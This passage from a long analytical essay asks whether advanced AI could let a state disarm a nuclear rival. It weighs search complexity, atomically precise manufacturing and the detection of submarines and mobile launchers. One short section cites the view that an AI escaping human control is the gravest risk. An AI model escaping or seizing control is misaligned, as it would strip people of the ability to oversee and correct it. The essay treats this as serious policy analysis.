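Geist's case also relies on the use of deception in war. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* for Insight Turkey, explains that computers that combine huge amounts of sensor data have to take shortcuts, which an enemy can exploit with decoys and artificial signals. Geist calls machines built to spread this kind of confusion "fog-of-war machines", a term that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang later used in their list of weapons. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) had already written in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection seemed to be winning, although American planners had hoped for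 decades that computers would let them see everything on the battlefield.

The defender also knows its own launchers and submarines better than the attacker does, so it can simulate an attack and find out which countermeasures work. The attacker has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures will be. Lin considers this advantage vital, and most analyses leave it out. Lin adds that earlier defenders did develop countermeasures. States responded to missile defences by putting several warheads and decoys on each missile, and air forces responded to radar by jamming it and flying low.

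### Does the mathematics apply to a real search?

Lin admires the book but identifies two gaps in how it applies complexity theory to war. Geist's result describes the worst case, which a commander may never face. Many searches could be much easier, and designers who understand their problem well may be able to show that theirs is one of the easier ones.

In chess, for example, computers beat every human player even though nobody has worked out perfect play and there are far too many possible games to search. They rely on good rules of thumb, which may not exist for every problem. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that much of AI consists of finding such rules for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but argues that there are some classes of problems a superhuman intelligence could not solve well, even approximately. His argument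 is general and does not establish whether hunting for nuclear weapons is one of these problems.

Worst-case theorems don't show that every search is hard, and some real searches have been fairly easy. According to Pimpale, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, long before modern AI. He also points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker who achieved complete surprise would have only a few submarines to look for.

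The defender, however, has every reason to make the search as hard as possible. It can send its launchers onto the roads, vary their routes and add decoys until the attacker faces something closer to Geist's worst case. The mathematics shows that very hard cases exist, but whether a particular country can afford to create one depends on practical questions, such as how much a convincing decoy costs and how many kinds of sensor it has to fool.

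The other gap is that an attacker may accept an approximate answer. Computers can often find a nearly optimal solution with far less work than the best one, sometimes with a guaranteed limit on how far off it is. In Lin's example, the solution is within a factor of two of the best possible. That might be good enough for a general looking for enemy tanks, but in a disarming strike it could mean finding only half the launchers that a perfect search would find. Even finding 99 per cent of 300 launchers would miss three.

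An approximate search would therefore help only an attacker who had some way to deal with the remaining weapons, such as missile defence. Geist convincingly warns that more data and faster computers won't automatically expose every weapon, but he doesn't prove that no AI could ever find enough of them. His case for decoys and other countermeasures is stronger, because it requires only that the defender be able to keep making the search harder, not that the search be impossible.

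### Could a superintelligence do what we can't imagine?

Some critics object that people can't say what a superintelligence couldn't do. Rendall and colleagues make a version of this objection in an October 2026 paper, replying to Fearon, who had asked how anyone could usefully define superintelligence if by hypothesis we can't yet conceive of it. They argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

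They are right about the logic, but they direct the objection mainly at people who dismiss the risk of losing control of AI. It has less force against Fearon's argument about a first strike. He looked for obstacles that would remain however capable AI became, such as private random choices and the lack of a full test. He didn't call superintelligence improbable just because he couldn't picture it. To answer him, a critic would have to show how an AI could overcome those obstacles, or why an attacker could ignore them.

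Rendall and colleagues also cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have powers traditionally attributed to gods. On this view, people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla could not have foreseen rifles or helicopters, and we might be just as wrong about which defences are safe.

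The gorilla comparison is a good reason to distrust confident predictions in either direction, but it can't be used to estimate odds. It also differs from a contest between two states in an important way, because gorillas have no AI, while a nuclear power a few months or years behind the leader would have advanced AI to help it hide weapons, spot weaknesses and design decoys. The comparison works better for a struggle between people and an AI that has escaped their control. Rendall and colleagues consider this the most serious possibility, and they suggest that the real question may be whether people would still be in charge.

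### Why a cleverer side can still lose

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches conclusions close to Fearon's by studying how wars are fought. His *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that armies learn to be unpredictable because predictable ones lose. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, in which a player varies its moves so that no single reply always wins. Even a perfectly intelligent player will lose to such an opponent a good part of the time, and will suffer some damage even when it wins.

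Weisiger's main historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, a gamble that people often remember as a triumph of superior planning. The Germans misled the Allies about where the main attack would come and sent their tanks through the Ardennes forest. If the French and British commanders had realised this sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. Weisiger thinks an AGI might have identified this plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed. The example also shows a weakness in any argument that relies on leaders being cautious, because Hitler's government took the risk and a future leader might take a similar one with nuclear weapons.

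Weisiger expects that a military AGI would also have blind spots, especially when it was new. Today's AI can solve difficult problems yet make elementary mistakes, and an enemy would search for similar mistakes in a military AGI. Any system that gave one side a large advantage would also become the other side's main target. In a war between well-armed powers, few such systems would survive for long, and the leading side would have to keep replacing them. Its advantage would then depend on how fast its factories could produce replacements as well as on how well its AI could plan.

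This argument applies better to a long war than to a disarming strike. In a long war, each side can watch what the other does and respond, as Russia and Ukraine have done with drones, jamming and anti-drone nets. A surprise attack is meant to end the war before the victim can learn anything, so the victim has to rely on preparations it has already made.

Even a complete military victory might not give the winner political control. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan. He doubts that AI-written propaganda would solve the problem, since no message, however well phrased, persuades people to act against their core interests. People who suspected that a foreign machine was writing their news might resist more fiercely. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with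 non-nuclear countries, so a state that gained a nuclear monopoly might still fail to get its way in ordinary disputes.

These cases are a reasonable warning, but they aren't conclusive. Germany and Japan accepted occupation and new constitutions after their total defeat in the Second World War, and a less scrupulous conqueror might use far more violence than the United States did in Iraq. How much control the winner needs depends on what counts as a decisive advantage. Bostrom's definition requires it to impose its will on everyone in all matters, which makes popular resistance a serious obstacle. Pimpale's narrower definition only requires it to stop other states from developing stronger technology. It could do that without governing foreign territory, by destroying other states' laboratories and chip factories whenever they tried to rebuild.

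## What theory and laboratory work show about atomically precise manufacturing

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed atomically precise manufacturing in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and analysed it in a technical one, *Nanosystems* (1992). He imagined "nanofactories", perhaps small enough to stand on a desk, full of machines tens to hundreds of nanometres across. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, the width of a few atoms. The machines would push reactive molecules together at chosen points to bond them, and larger machines would join the pieces into parts and then finished products. The raw materials would be simple chemicals of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

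*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), an overview by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists the performance Drexler calculated in *Nanosystems*. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second. A nanofactory could build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and a set of factories could double itself in the same time. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation placed one atom, building the object in 10,000 seconds would take about five million billion devices. Nobody could make that many one by one, so the proposal depends on machines that can build more machines.

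This general manufacturing ability would matter more to a military than any single product. If a rival found a way to counter a state's best drone, a state with nanofactories could redesign the drone, test it and replace the whole fleet within days. Open Philanthropy expects that nanofactories could make everything modern industry makes and more, and that engineers could test designs faster because they could make each part on the spot. It is especially worried about new kinds of drone and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Chemistry can't turn one element into another, however, so even a state that could build centrifuges this way would still need uranium.

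### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who debated him in *Chemical & Engineering News*. According to the encyclopaedia article *K. Eric Drexler*, Smalley first objected that the machines would have "fat fingers". He argued that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would not all fit into so small a space. He later argued that any workable machine would have to resemble an enzyme, a protein that speeds up reactions in living cells, and would work only in water.

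Drexler replied that Smalley was attacking something he had never proposed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he says critics treated his "assemblers" as universal machines able to make any possible object, although he had denied this in *Engines of Creation*. *Nanosystems* covers a narrower range of materials and products and argues for them more cautiously. Its machines would hold reactive molecules and guide them into contact, so that they bond through ordinary chemical reactions, rather than pick up loose atoms with fingers.

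Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible. Drexler relied on calculations from accepted physics and on the ribosome, a molecular machine in every living cell that joins amino acids into proteins in an exact order. The ribosome proves that molecular machines can build precise products, but it works in water and makes only proteins. Smalley relied on his knowledge of how chemical reactions behave, which gave good reason to doubt Drexler's proposal but did not prove it impossible.

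The US National Academies reviewed the idea in 2006 at Congress's request. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a forecast. It thought nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such factories, or the range of reactions they could use. It also criticized the lack of experimental demonstrations for many of the underlying concepts and recommended funding some. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had been more dismissive in 2004, saying they had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. But they gave the subject only parts of two pages and seem to have had the assemblers of *Engines of Creation* in mind.

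Open Philanthropy's investigation found little consensus. The five people interviewed generally thought that some form of the technology was possible in principle, but the physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that engineers could get from soft machines made of biological molecules, which work in water, to the hard, dry machines of *Nanosystems*, though he couldn't rule it out. Five interviews are a small sample, and Nick Beckstead, who wrote the overview, had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He acknowledged that the overview drew heavily on Drexler's views because so few other people had worked on the subject.

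Some of the disagreement arises because people use one name for several technologies. Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022) distinguishes them. The most basic version, molecular machines that assemble small molecules into something useful, already exists in nature. Snodin gives even odds that engineers could ever build a complex version, with stiff parts working quickly in a vacuum. His odds fall to between 5 and 25 per cent for a complex version that can also make a wide range of products, at no more than $1,000 a kilogram, and produce its own weight in them every three days. Only this last version would transform a state's military production. Snodin stresses that these figures are rough personal guesses.

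### What laboratories can do

Researchers have been moving single atoms since 1989, when a team at IBM positioned xenon atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope. This instrument holds a sharp needle just above a surface and detects the atoms below from a tiny electric current. The needle can also push atoms. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026), a review of such microscopy, describes how computers were steering needles to assemble flat patterns without human help more than a decade ago. One team built a prototype memory with many thousands of automatic moves.

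Arranging atoms on a surface is easier than bonding them into a solid structure. The closest work to Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has government support. The tip of an ordinary scanning tunneling microscope is irregular, so nobody knows exactly which of its atoms will take part in a reaction. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by standing specially designed molecules upright on a surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them. The molecules are used both to image the chip and to change it. In 27 of 28 trials, a molecule removed a single hydrogen atom from the chip.

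The company published two larger demonstrations in 2026. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed carbon atoms in pairs, with success rates of 84 to 97 per cent depending on the step. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms, and they extended some pairs into chains of four. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) removed silicon atoms. Their original tool molecule often left carbon behind instead, but a redesigned one removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to carve shapes about ten atoms in size.

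These experiments weaken the "fat fingers" objection by showing that a machine can bring a molecule to a chosen spot and form or break a strong bond there, fairly reliably and without fingers. They also provide some of the evidence that the National Academies found missing. But they cover only a few reactions, on silicon, in a vacuum and at extreme cold. The carbon experiments ran at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the silicon experiments at up to 77 degrees above it.

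Errors are still far too common for a factory. At the 93 per cent success rate that Cowie and colleagues achieved for a single carbon pair, nine placements would all succeed about half the time, and a hundred would all succeed less than once in a thousand. Even 163 successes without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent. A diamond part 100 nanometres across, smaller than most bacteria, contains about 180 million atoms, so an error rate of one in a million would still leave about 180 faults. Correcting errors would help, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom, but a factory would have to make such repairs automatically and extremely fast.

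Speed is a bigger problem. *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2024) describes a needle that strips hydrogen from silicon with atomic precision at 10 nanometres a second. That is about 50 atoms a second, so one needle would need some 400,000 years to strip a square centimetre. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) discusses needles that move at nearly a micrometre a second, about a hundred times as fast, and arrays of needles working in parallel, although controlling a large array "remains a significant challenge". At the higher speed, a million needles would take a day and a half to remove one layer of hydrogen from that area, before any building began.

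| | Laboratory results by 2026 | Drexler's factory |
|---|---|---|
| Size of product | Flat patterns needing thousands of moves; 18 carbon atoms bonded in place | One kilogram, about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms |
| Speed of one device | About 50 hydrogen atoms removed a second | More than a million operations a second |
| Devices working together | One or a few needles | Millions of billions |
| Making copies of itself | Not attempted | Doubles in under three hours |

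### Whether AI has changed the pace

Drexler prefers a different route, which starts with machines made of protein or DNA that assemble themselves in water, and uses them to build harder and more capable machines in stages. The main difficulty was designing proteins that would fold into the right shape. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, first published in 2024, Drexler says that AI programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have overcome this after 40 years of disappointing progress. But he adds that the chain of further developments "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices.

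That concession is more credible because it comes from the idea's chief advocate. Better protein design gives engineers better building blocks, but they still have to make a protein machine that positions other molecules on command. Snodin reported in 2022 that nobody had demonstrated one.

AI has made less difference to work with needles. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a program that learned by trial and error to slide carbon monoxide molecules across copper and built a honeycomb pattern with them. The program saves researchers tedious work, but automatic assembly predates this kind of AI, and each move is still slow. CBN's progress came from a new kind of microscope and better-designed molecules, with the help of conventional chemical simulations. The 2026 review leaves open whether AI control, with error correction,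 could extend atom-by-atom building to objects large enough to see.

AI might eventually help most with design, because a nanofactory would need enormous numbers of parts that work together. Drexler expects design to become the main constraint again, and AI to determine how fast it advances. He also thinks nanofactories matter less than they once seemed to, since AI will expand production through robotics and automated research anyway.

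### What self-copying factories would do to rival states

Mark Gubrud argues in his 1997 conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* that the main danger is a contest between near equals. If factories can copy themselves, production doubles with each generation, so a state that starts one generation late has half as much of everything as its rival. Gubrud thinks a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. Each side would therefore feel pressure to start building before the other, and then to strike before it fell behind.

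The advantage from a head start depends on the doubling time. The table compares the doubling time Gubrud suggests for an advanced system, the one given in *Nanosystems*, and the longest that would meet Snodin's definition of the transformative version.

| Doubling time | Head start that gives a tenfold lead | Time for one kilogram of factory to become a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (Gubrud) | 50 minutes | 7.5 hours |
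| 10,000 seconds (*Nanosystems*) | 9 hours | 3.5 days |
| 3 days (Snodin) | 10 days | 3 months |

Doubling can't continue for long, however. Suppose the factories took their carbon from carbon dioxide. Drexler suggests nanofactories might use five to ten times the minimum energy that chemistry requires. At five times the minimum, making a million tonnes of carbon products would take about as much electricity as the United States generates in four days. At the *Nanosystems* pace, the factories would use half of that electricity in the last three hours, drawing more than twice the world's electricity output. Richer raw materials would need less energy, and the factories could build their own solar panels, but the panels would need land and sunlight. Gubrud accepts that shortages of matter and energy would slow the race, perhaps within hours, but doubts they would end it. In his account, each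 side would keep improving its weapons and try to seize more material from disputed areas. Huge rival forces would sit side by side in the oceans and in space, and whichever side fired first would gain the most.

Gubrud nevertheless doubts that any state will gain a decisive lead. Being early is very expensive, so even a crash programme would put a country only a few years ahead, and the industry would probably develop in several countries at once. A nuclear state that fell behind could also enlarge its arsenal. He estimates that a country with America's resources could make hundreds of thousands of warheads using conventional technology, and notes that nanomachines might be especially vulnerable to radiation.

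Gubrud's two arguments are in tension. If a delay of hours matters, a lead of a few years would be overwhelming, and he agrees that a state far enough ahead could probably disarm every rival. It could dig deep shelters for its whole population, produce interceptors in almost any number and sneak insect-sized saboteurs into enemy bases. His doubts about a decisive lead are partly political, since he thinks democratic leaders would hardly dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. Such caution might stop a state from using its advantage, but it wouldn't remove the advantage.

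Umbrello and Baum (2018) are more hopeful in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, which weighs the effects of atomically precise manufacturing on wealth, the environment, war, surveillance, AI and space travel. They consider arms races far from inevitable, since only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons and only two of those raced without limit. Armed forces have also come to prefer precise weapons to hugely destructive ones. If the technology made precise conventional weapons cheap, states might feel able to give up their nuclear weapons. However, terrorists or reckless governments could also use it to build powerful arsenals in secret. Umbrello and Baum tentatively expect the military effects to be good on balance, but they don't quantify any of them.

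Their case for disarmament is strongest if rivals acquire the technology together. If only one state had it, the others might see its cheap, precise weapons as a way to destroy their nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. They would then have more reason to keep their arsenals or, as Gubrud expects, to enlarge them.

### Feasibility, dates and copying

No known law of physics rules out a nanofactory, and recent experiments have made its basic chemical step more credible. Nobody has shown that the step can be made fast, accurate and cheap enough for large-scale production, and a military advantage would depend on all three.

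Published forecasts vary widely. In interviews in 2014 and 2015, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, told Open Philanthropy that a well-funded and well-organised effort might succeed within a decade. No such effort followed, so their forecast remains untested. The economist Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that atomically precise manufacturing would take 100 to 300 years. Snodin estimated that the field had come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years, which at a steady pace would leave more than 300 years to go. If AI made progress ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose for technology in general, the rest would take about 30 years. Snodin's median date for the technology's arrival, assuming it is possible at all, was 2110.

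He put the chance of success by 2040 at 4 to 5 per cent. Most of that came from multiplying a 16 per cent chance that AI would transform the world by then, a 50 per cent chance that the technology is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that such an AI would develop it in time. The first figure looks too low after the AI progress of the past four years. Raising it to 80 per cent and keeping the other two gives a 16 per cent chance of success by 2040, and raising it to 100 per cent gives only 20 per cent. But the 40 per cent should also rise if such AI arrives early, because it would have more years to develop the technology.

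Rivals would probably notice efforts to develop atomically precise manufacturing before they succeeded. Snodin expects years of visible work, and thinks informed people would notice even a secret programme, for instance because the relevant scientists had stopped publishing. He names two main exceptions: AI could greatly speed up development, or work with scanning microscopes could progress unexpectedly quickly. He identified the Canadian Bank Note project as one of the two main efforts in scanning microscopy. Its results since December 2025 are an early sign of the second exception, although a pattern of 18 atoms is only a small step towards a factory.

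Once a nanofactory existed, rivals could copy the technology unusually fast. A spy could steal the design files in seconds, but they would be of little use without a nanofactory to use them in, and building the first one would be the hardest step. A rival that obtained a single working nanofactory might need only energy and common chemicals to make more. The leader could try to prevent this by locking its machines so that they could not make weapons or more nanofactories. Drexler has suggested a similar restriction to keep weapons from people who would misuse them.

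A rival's factories would double their capacity as quickly as the leader's. If capacity doubled every three days, a rival that started a month late would have about a thousandth of the leader's capacity, but it would begin to catch up once the leader ran short of energy or materials. The leader would therefore have to act within weeks or months. To win a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, it would have to build enough sensors, interceptors or other weapons in that time to defeat retaliation.

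## What sensor studies show about finding submarines and mobile launchers

Cheap factories would help an attacker build many sensors, but those sensors would still have to find a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, which survive by hiding. Seawater blocks most of the signals that could reveal a submarine. A launcher on a road is visible from above, so its crew has to keep it moving, put it under cover or make it hard to tell from other vehicles.

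### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater absorbs radio waves, so radar can't detect objects far below the surface, and light fades within a couple of hundred metres. Sound travels much farther, so navies hunt submarines mainly with passive sonar, listening through underwater microphones. The microphones also pick up waves, animals and merchant ships, and changes in the water's temperature bend the sound.

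Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* how engineers make submarines even harder to hear, for example by mounting machinery so that its vibrations don't reach the hull. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally run into each other, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. A hunter can instead use active sonar, sending out a pulse of sound and listening for the echo. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, so the submarine has time to leave.

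A submarine also leaves a wake, changes the temperature of the water around it and slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The magnetic distortion is detectable only at close range. Radar satellites can sometimes detect traces of a wake on the surface, but Stefanick finds no evidence that the satellites can reliably track a deep, slow submarine in the open ocean.

The area to search is also vast. American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, in "bastions" that their ships, aircraft and mines can protect. Stefanick estimates that each country's bastions cover very roughly three million square kilometres.

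Stefanick calculates how long a search of a bastion would take on assumptions that heavily favour the hunters. Ten American attack submarines, which are built to hunt other vessels, look for five missile submarines. The hunters know which region each missile submarine is patrolling, never miss one that comes within range, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. After about 180 days, they would have a 95 per cent chance of having found any particular submarine and a 77 per cent chance of having found all five, up from about 10 per cent for all five after 60 days. The search takes so long partly because a moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched. American patrol areas are about ten times as large, so a similar search there would take around five years.

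In this simple model, search time is inversely proportional to the number of hunters, so a hundred times as many would cut a 180-day search to less than two days. This is why cheap uncrewed vehicles worry some analysts. But the model leaves out the false alarms that a real search would produce.

### The problem of false alarms

Suppose an area contains 10 submarines and 10,000 other contacts, such as whales and fishing boats. A detector catches 95 per cent of the submarines and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It will raise about 110 alarms, and about 100 of them will be false because submarines are so rare among the contacts.

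A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Of the 110 contacts, about nine submarines and one false alarm would then pass both. But each test misses some submarines, so requiring a contact to pass both lowers the chance of catching all ten from 60 per cent to 36 per cent. The mistakes may well be related, since a decoy that plays recorded submarine noise could fool two listening devices as easily as one.

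Stefanick notes that searching a large area requires thousands or millions of such judgements every hour. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses the faintest signals, which come from the quietest submarines.

An attacker also has to keep track of a submarine after finding it. Tracking programs join successive contacts into a path, and when there are many false contacts, the programs produce convincing paths for submarines that don't exist. Above a certain density of false contacts, which varies by system, a program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. A more intelligent AI therefore can't always make up for poor sensors, but it might design sensors with a clearer signal, which would produce fewer false contacts.

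### How the United States once tracked Soviet submarines

The United States tracked many Soviet missile submarines during part of the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". American attack submarines could wait near Soviet ports and follow each missile submarine as it left, so they didn't have to search the ocean.

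According to Stefanick, American submarines could follow other submarines because they were much quieter. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the follower has to change position repeatedly and compare directions. American submarines could move fast enough to do this without being heard. They were also numerous, with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

The advantage ended when the Soviet Union built quieter submarines. Its later Akula class was about as hard to hear as the American Los Angeles class. John Walker, an American naval officer, probably helped the Soviet Union by selling it secrets from the late 1960s until 1985. Those secrets are likely to have revealed how easily the Americans could hear Soviet submarines. Soviet missile submarines also moved into defended waters called bastions, where an American submarine following them was in more danger.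 By 2022 the United States had only 50 attack submarines, and Stefanick thinks the country is very unlikely to regain such an acoustic advantage over Russia or China.

This history shows that a superpower's submarines can be exposed for years, so we shouldn't assume they are inherently safe. But the Americans exploited a fault that Soviet engineers could correct. James Fanell, a retired naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines had become too quiet for the United States to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. He wanted the US Navy to follow every one from port. That would tie up attack submarines that the United States would need for other tasks in a war over Taiwan.

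### What AI and uncrewed vehicles could add

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are weak evidence on their own, such as a faint sound, a small magnetic disturbance and a slight change in temperature. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, describes how AI, networks of sensors and autonomous vehicles are eroding the protection that submarines once got from being quiet. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* goes further and describes a scenario in which AI directs swarms of vessels that find missile submarines and follow them on patrol.

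The most recent academic assessment is much more sceptical. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a talk at MIT, Eli Sanchez made rough physical calculations for quantum sensors, AI, satellites, advanced acoustic sensors and lasers. He concluded that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors would not address the problems that limit detection today, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large technical advances. Only AI applied to passive sonar looked promising, and published results so far suggested gradual improvement. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reached the same conclusion and judged it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines would appear in the coming decades.

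Stefanick explains why AI may improve submarine detection only gradually. The best programs combine neural networks with knowledge of how sound moves through the sea, but even these do worse when the signal is faint relative to background noise. They also need recordings to learn from. A country can record its own coastal waters continuously, so AI may help it detect intruders there before it helps anyone search a distant ocean.

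Stefanick's comments on AI are somewhat dated, because the Department of Defense cleared his article for release in February 2024 and AI has improved greatly since then. His points about noise and distance have aged better, because they concern the signal that reaches the sensor and don't depend on how good the software is. Sanchez's work is newer but relies on unclassified research, and a navy that had learned to track its rival's submarines would have good reason to keep that secret.

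Small uncrewed vehicles would struggle to follow a missile submarine for long because they run out of energy. Stefanick considers a relay, in which each vehicle tracks the submarine until the next takes over. He estimates that covering ten million square kilometres would take about 100,000 vehicles, with many more in transit or under repair, and calls this impractical. At an assumed price of $1 million each, 100,000 vehicles would cost $100 billion, which a superpower could afford over several years. If AI cut the price tenfold, as Pimpale expects for military hardware in general, cost would hardly be an obstacle.

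Communication is a more serious problem. Stefanick's estimate assumes that the vehicles can signal to each other over ten kilometres, which would take a sound loud enough for the submarine to hear. Quieter signals would not carry as far, and halving the distance would quadruple the number of vehicles needed. Warming seas may also be making submarines harder to hear. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled how sound travels in warming water and found that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas studied.

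### The case for a transparent ocean

*Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University, is the fullest public argument that submarines will no longer be able to hide. They examined broad fields of science that might affect detection, rather than a few specific inventions. They chose the 2050s because submarines entering service in the 2030s will still be at sea then. Bradbury later wrote that they had found the oceans at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by that decade. Even after allowing for generous progress in hiding submarines, they expected concealment to be much less effective than it is today.

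The article *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*, from the university's magazine, explains their reasoning. A submarine changes the physical, chemical and biological state of the water it passes through, disturbs the magnetic field and gives off some radiation. Its designers have to suppress all of these traces, because a hunter may need to detect only one. The number of possible traces is a good reason not to rule out a breakthrough in detection.

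However, many of the traces can be detected only from nearby, and listing them doesn't show whether anyone could detect them across an ocean. The team used a method intended for poor, uncertain and even speculative data, so its conclusion can't be much firmer than the judgements that went into it. Similar predictions have failed before. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes a "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s, when Western analysts feared an invention that was never made.

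David Stupples, an electronics professor at City St George's, gives an earlier date. According to Asia Times, he thinks AI and networked sensors could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s.

| Assessment | Basis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stefanick | Search theory, Cold War history and published sensor research | Missile submarines reliable for 20 years and beyond |
| Sanchez | Rough physical calculations for each type of sensor | Threat highly unlikely in the coming decades |
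| Bradbury and colleagues | Structured judgements about broad fields of science | Oceans likely or very likely to be transparent by the 2050s |
| Stupples, in Asia Times | Expected progress in AI and networked sensors | Oceans could be transparent in the mid-2030s |

Stefanick and the Australian team disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Stefanick's conclusion covers the twenty years from 2025 to 2045, while the Australian forecast is for the decade after 2050. Sanchez and Stupples disagree much more. Sanchez has the better evidence, since he checked each type of sensor against its physical limits, while Stupples's date is based on a general expectation about AI.

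### Chinese claims in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control* published a study of an AI system that hunts submarines with sonar buoys, underwater sensors, radar and measurements of the water. Meng Hao, of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, led the work. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reported that only one submarine in 20 would escape. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) explained that this figure comes from computer simulations. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that a fully networked system of this kind was an interesting goal but seemed optimistic for now.

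*Chinese Submarine Warfare*, by Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal for the British defence institute RUSI, examines the claim. The simulation assumed several layers of connected sensors and presumably also detailed knowledge of the target's sound. China might meet these conditions in narrow passages or waters it controls, but American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away. The simulation is therefore better evidence of a danger to American attack submarines near China than of a danger to the American deterrent.

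Other assessments of China's abilities reach similar conclusions. Erickson (2026) told a US congressional commission that Chinese submarine hunting was uneven but improving. China is building layers of sensors inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, but remains much weaker beyond it. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told the same commission that China was partway through perhaps the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. This expansion could weaken America's advantage in conventional war long before it threatened American missile submarines.

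Two reports from 2026 show how easily a modest result can become a claim about submarines. Chen (2026), in *China's test flight of a giant coil array*, described an aircraft carrying a large electromagnetic detector. The underlying study, in a Chinese aeronautics journal, was about the system's engineering. Flying such a coil is an achievement, but finding a deep submarine with it would be much harder. In November, Republika's *Ilmuwan China Temukan 'Cerobong' Energi* (2026) asked whether a newly discovered "chimney" of energy in the deep sea was the key to exposing stealthy submarines. The article's summary said only that the discovery might improve models of underwater sound.

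### Finding mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines because cameras and radar work well over land. The best-known argument that these launchers are becoming vulnerable is *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. States have traditionally protected nuclear weapons by hardening them, as in a silo, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argued that computers were undermining both methods. They wrote that more accurate missiles could destroy hardened targets, and that better sensors could find hidden ones by detecting more kinds of signal, observing for longer and sending data faster.

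Lieber and Press illustrated the second point with North Korea, where radar satellites and drones could watch the roads that launchers use. But North Korea is an unusually easy place to find launchers. China is about 80 times its size and Russia about 140 times, and both could shoot down many of the drones. The example shows that small nuclear powers should worry, but it is weak evidence that large ones should.

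The number of satellites has grown quickly since 2017. Private companies have launched dozens of small radar satellites, which can take pictures through cloud and in darkness, and in 2024 the US National Reconnaissance Office began launching a large network of small spy satellites. More satellites mean shorter gaps between pictures. An hour after its last picture, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 35 square kilometres. The area to search is smaller still because the truck has to stay near a road.

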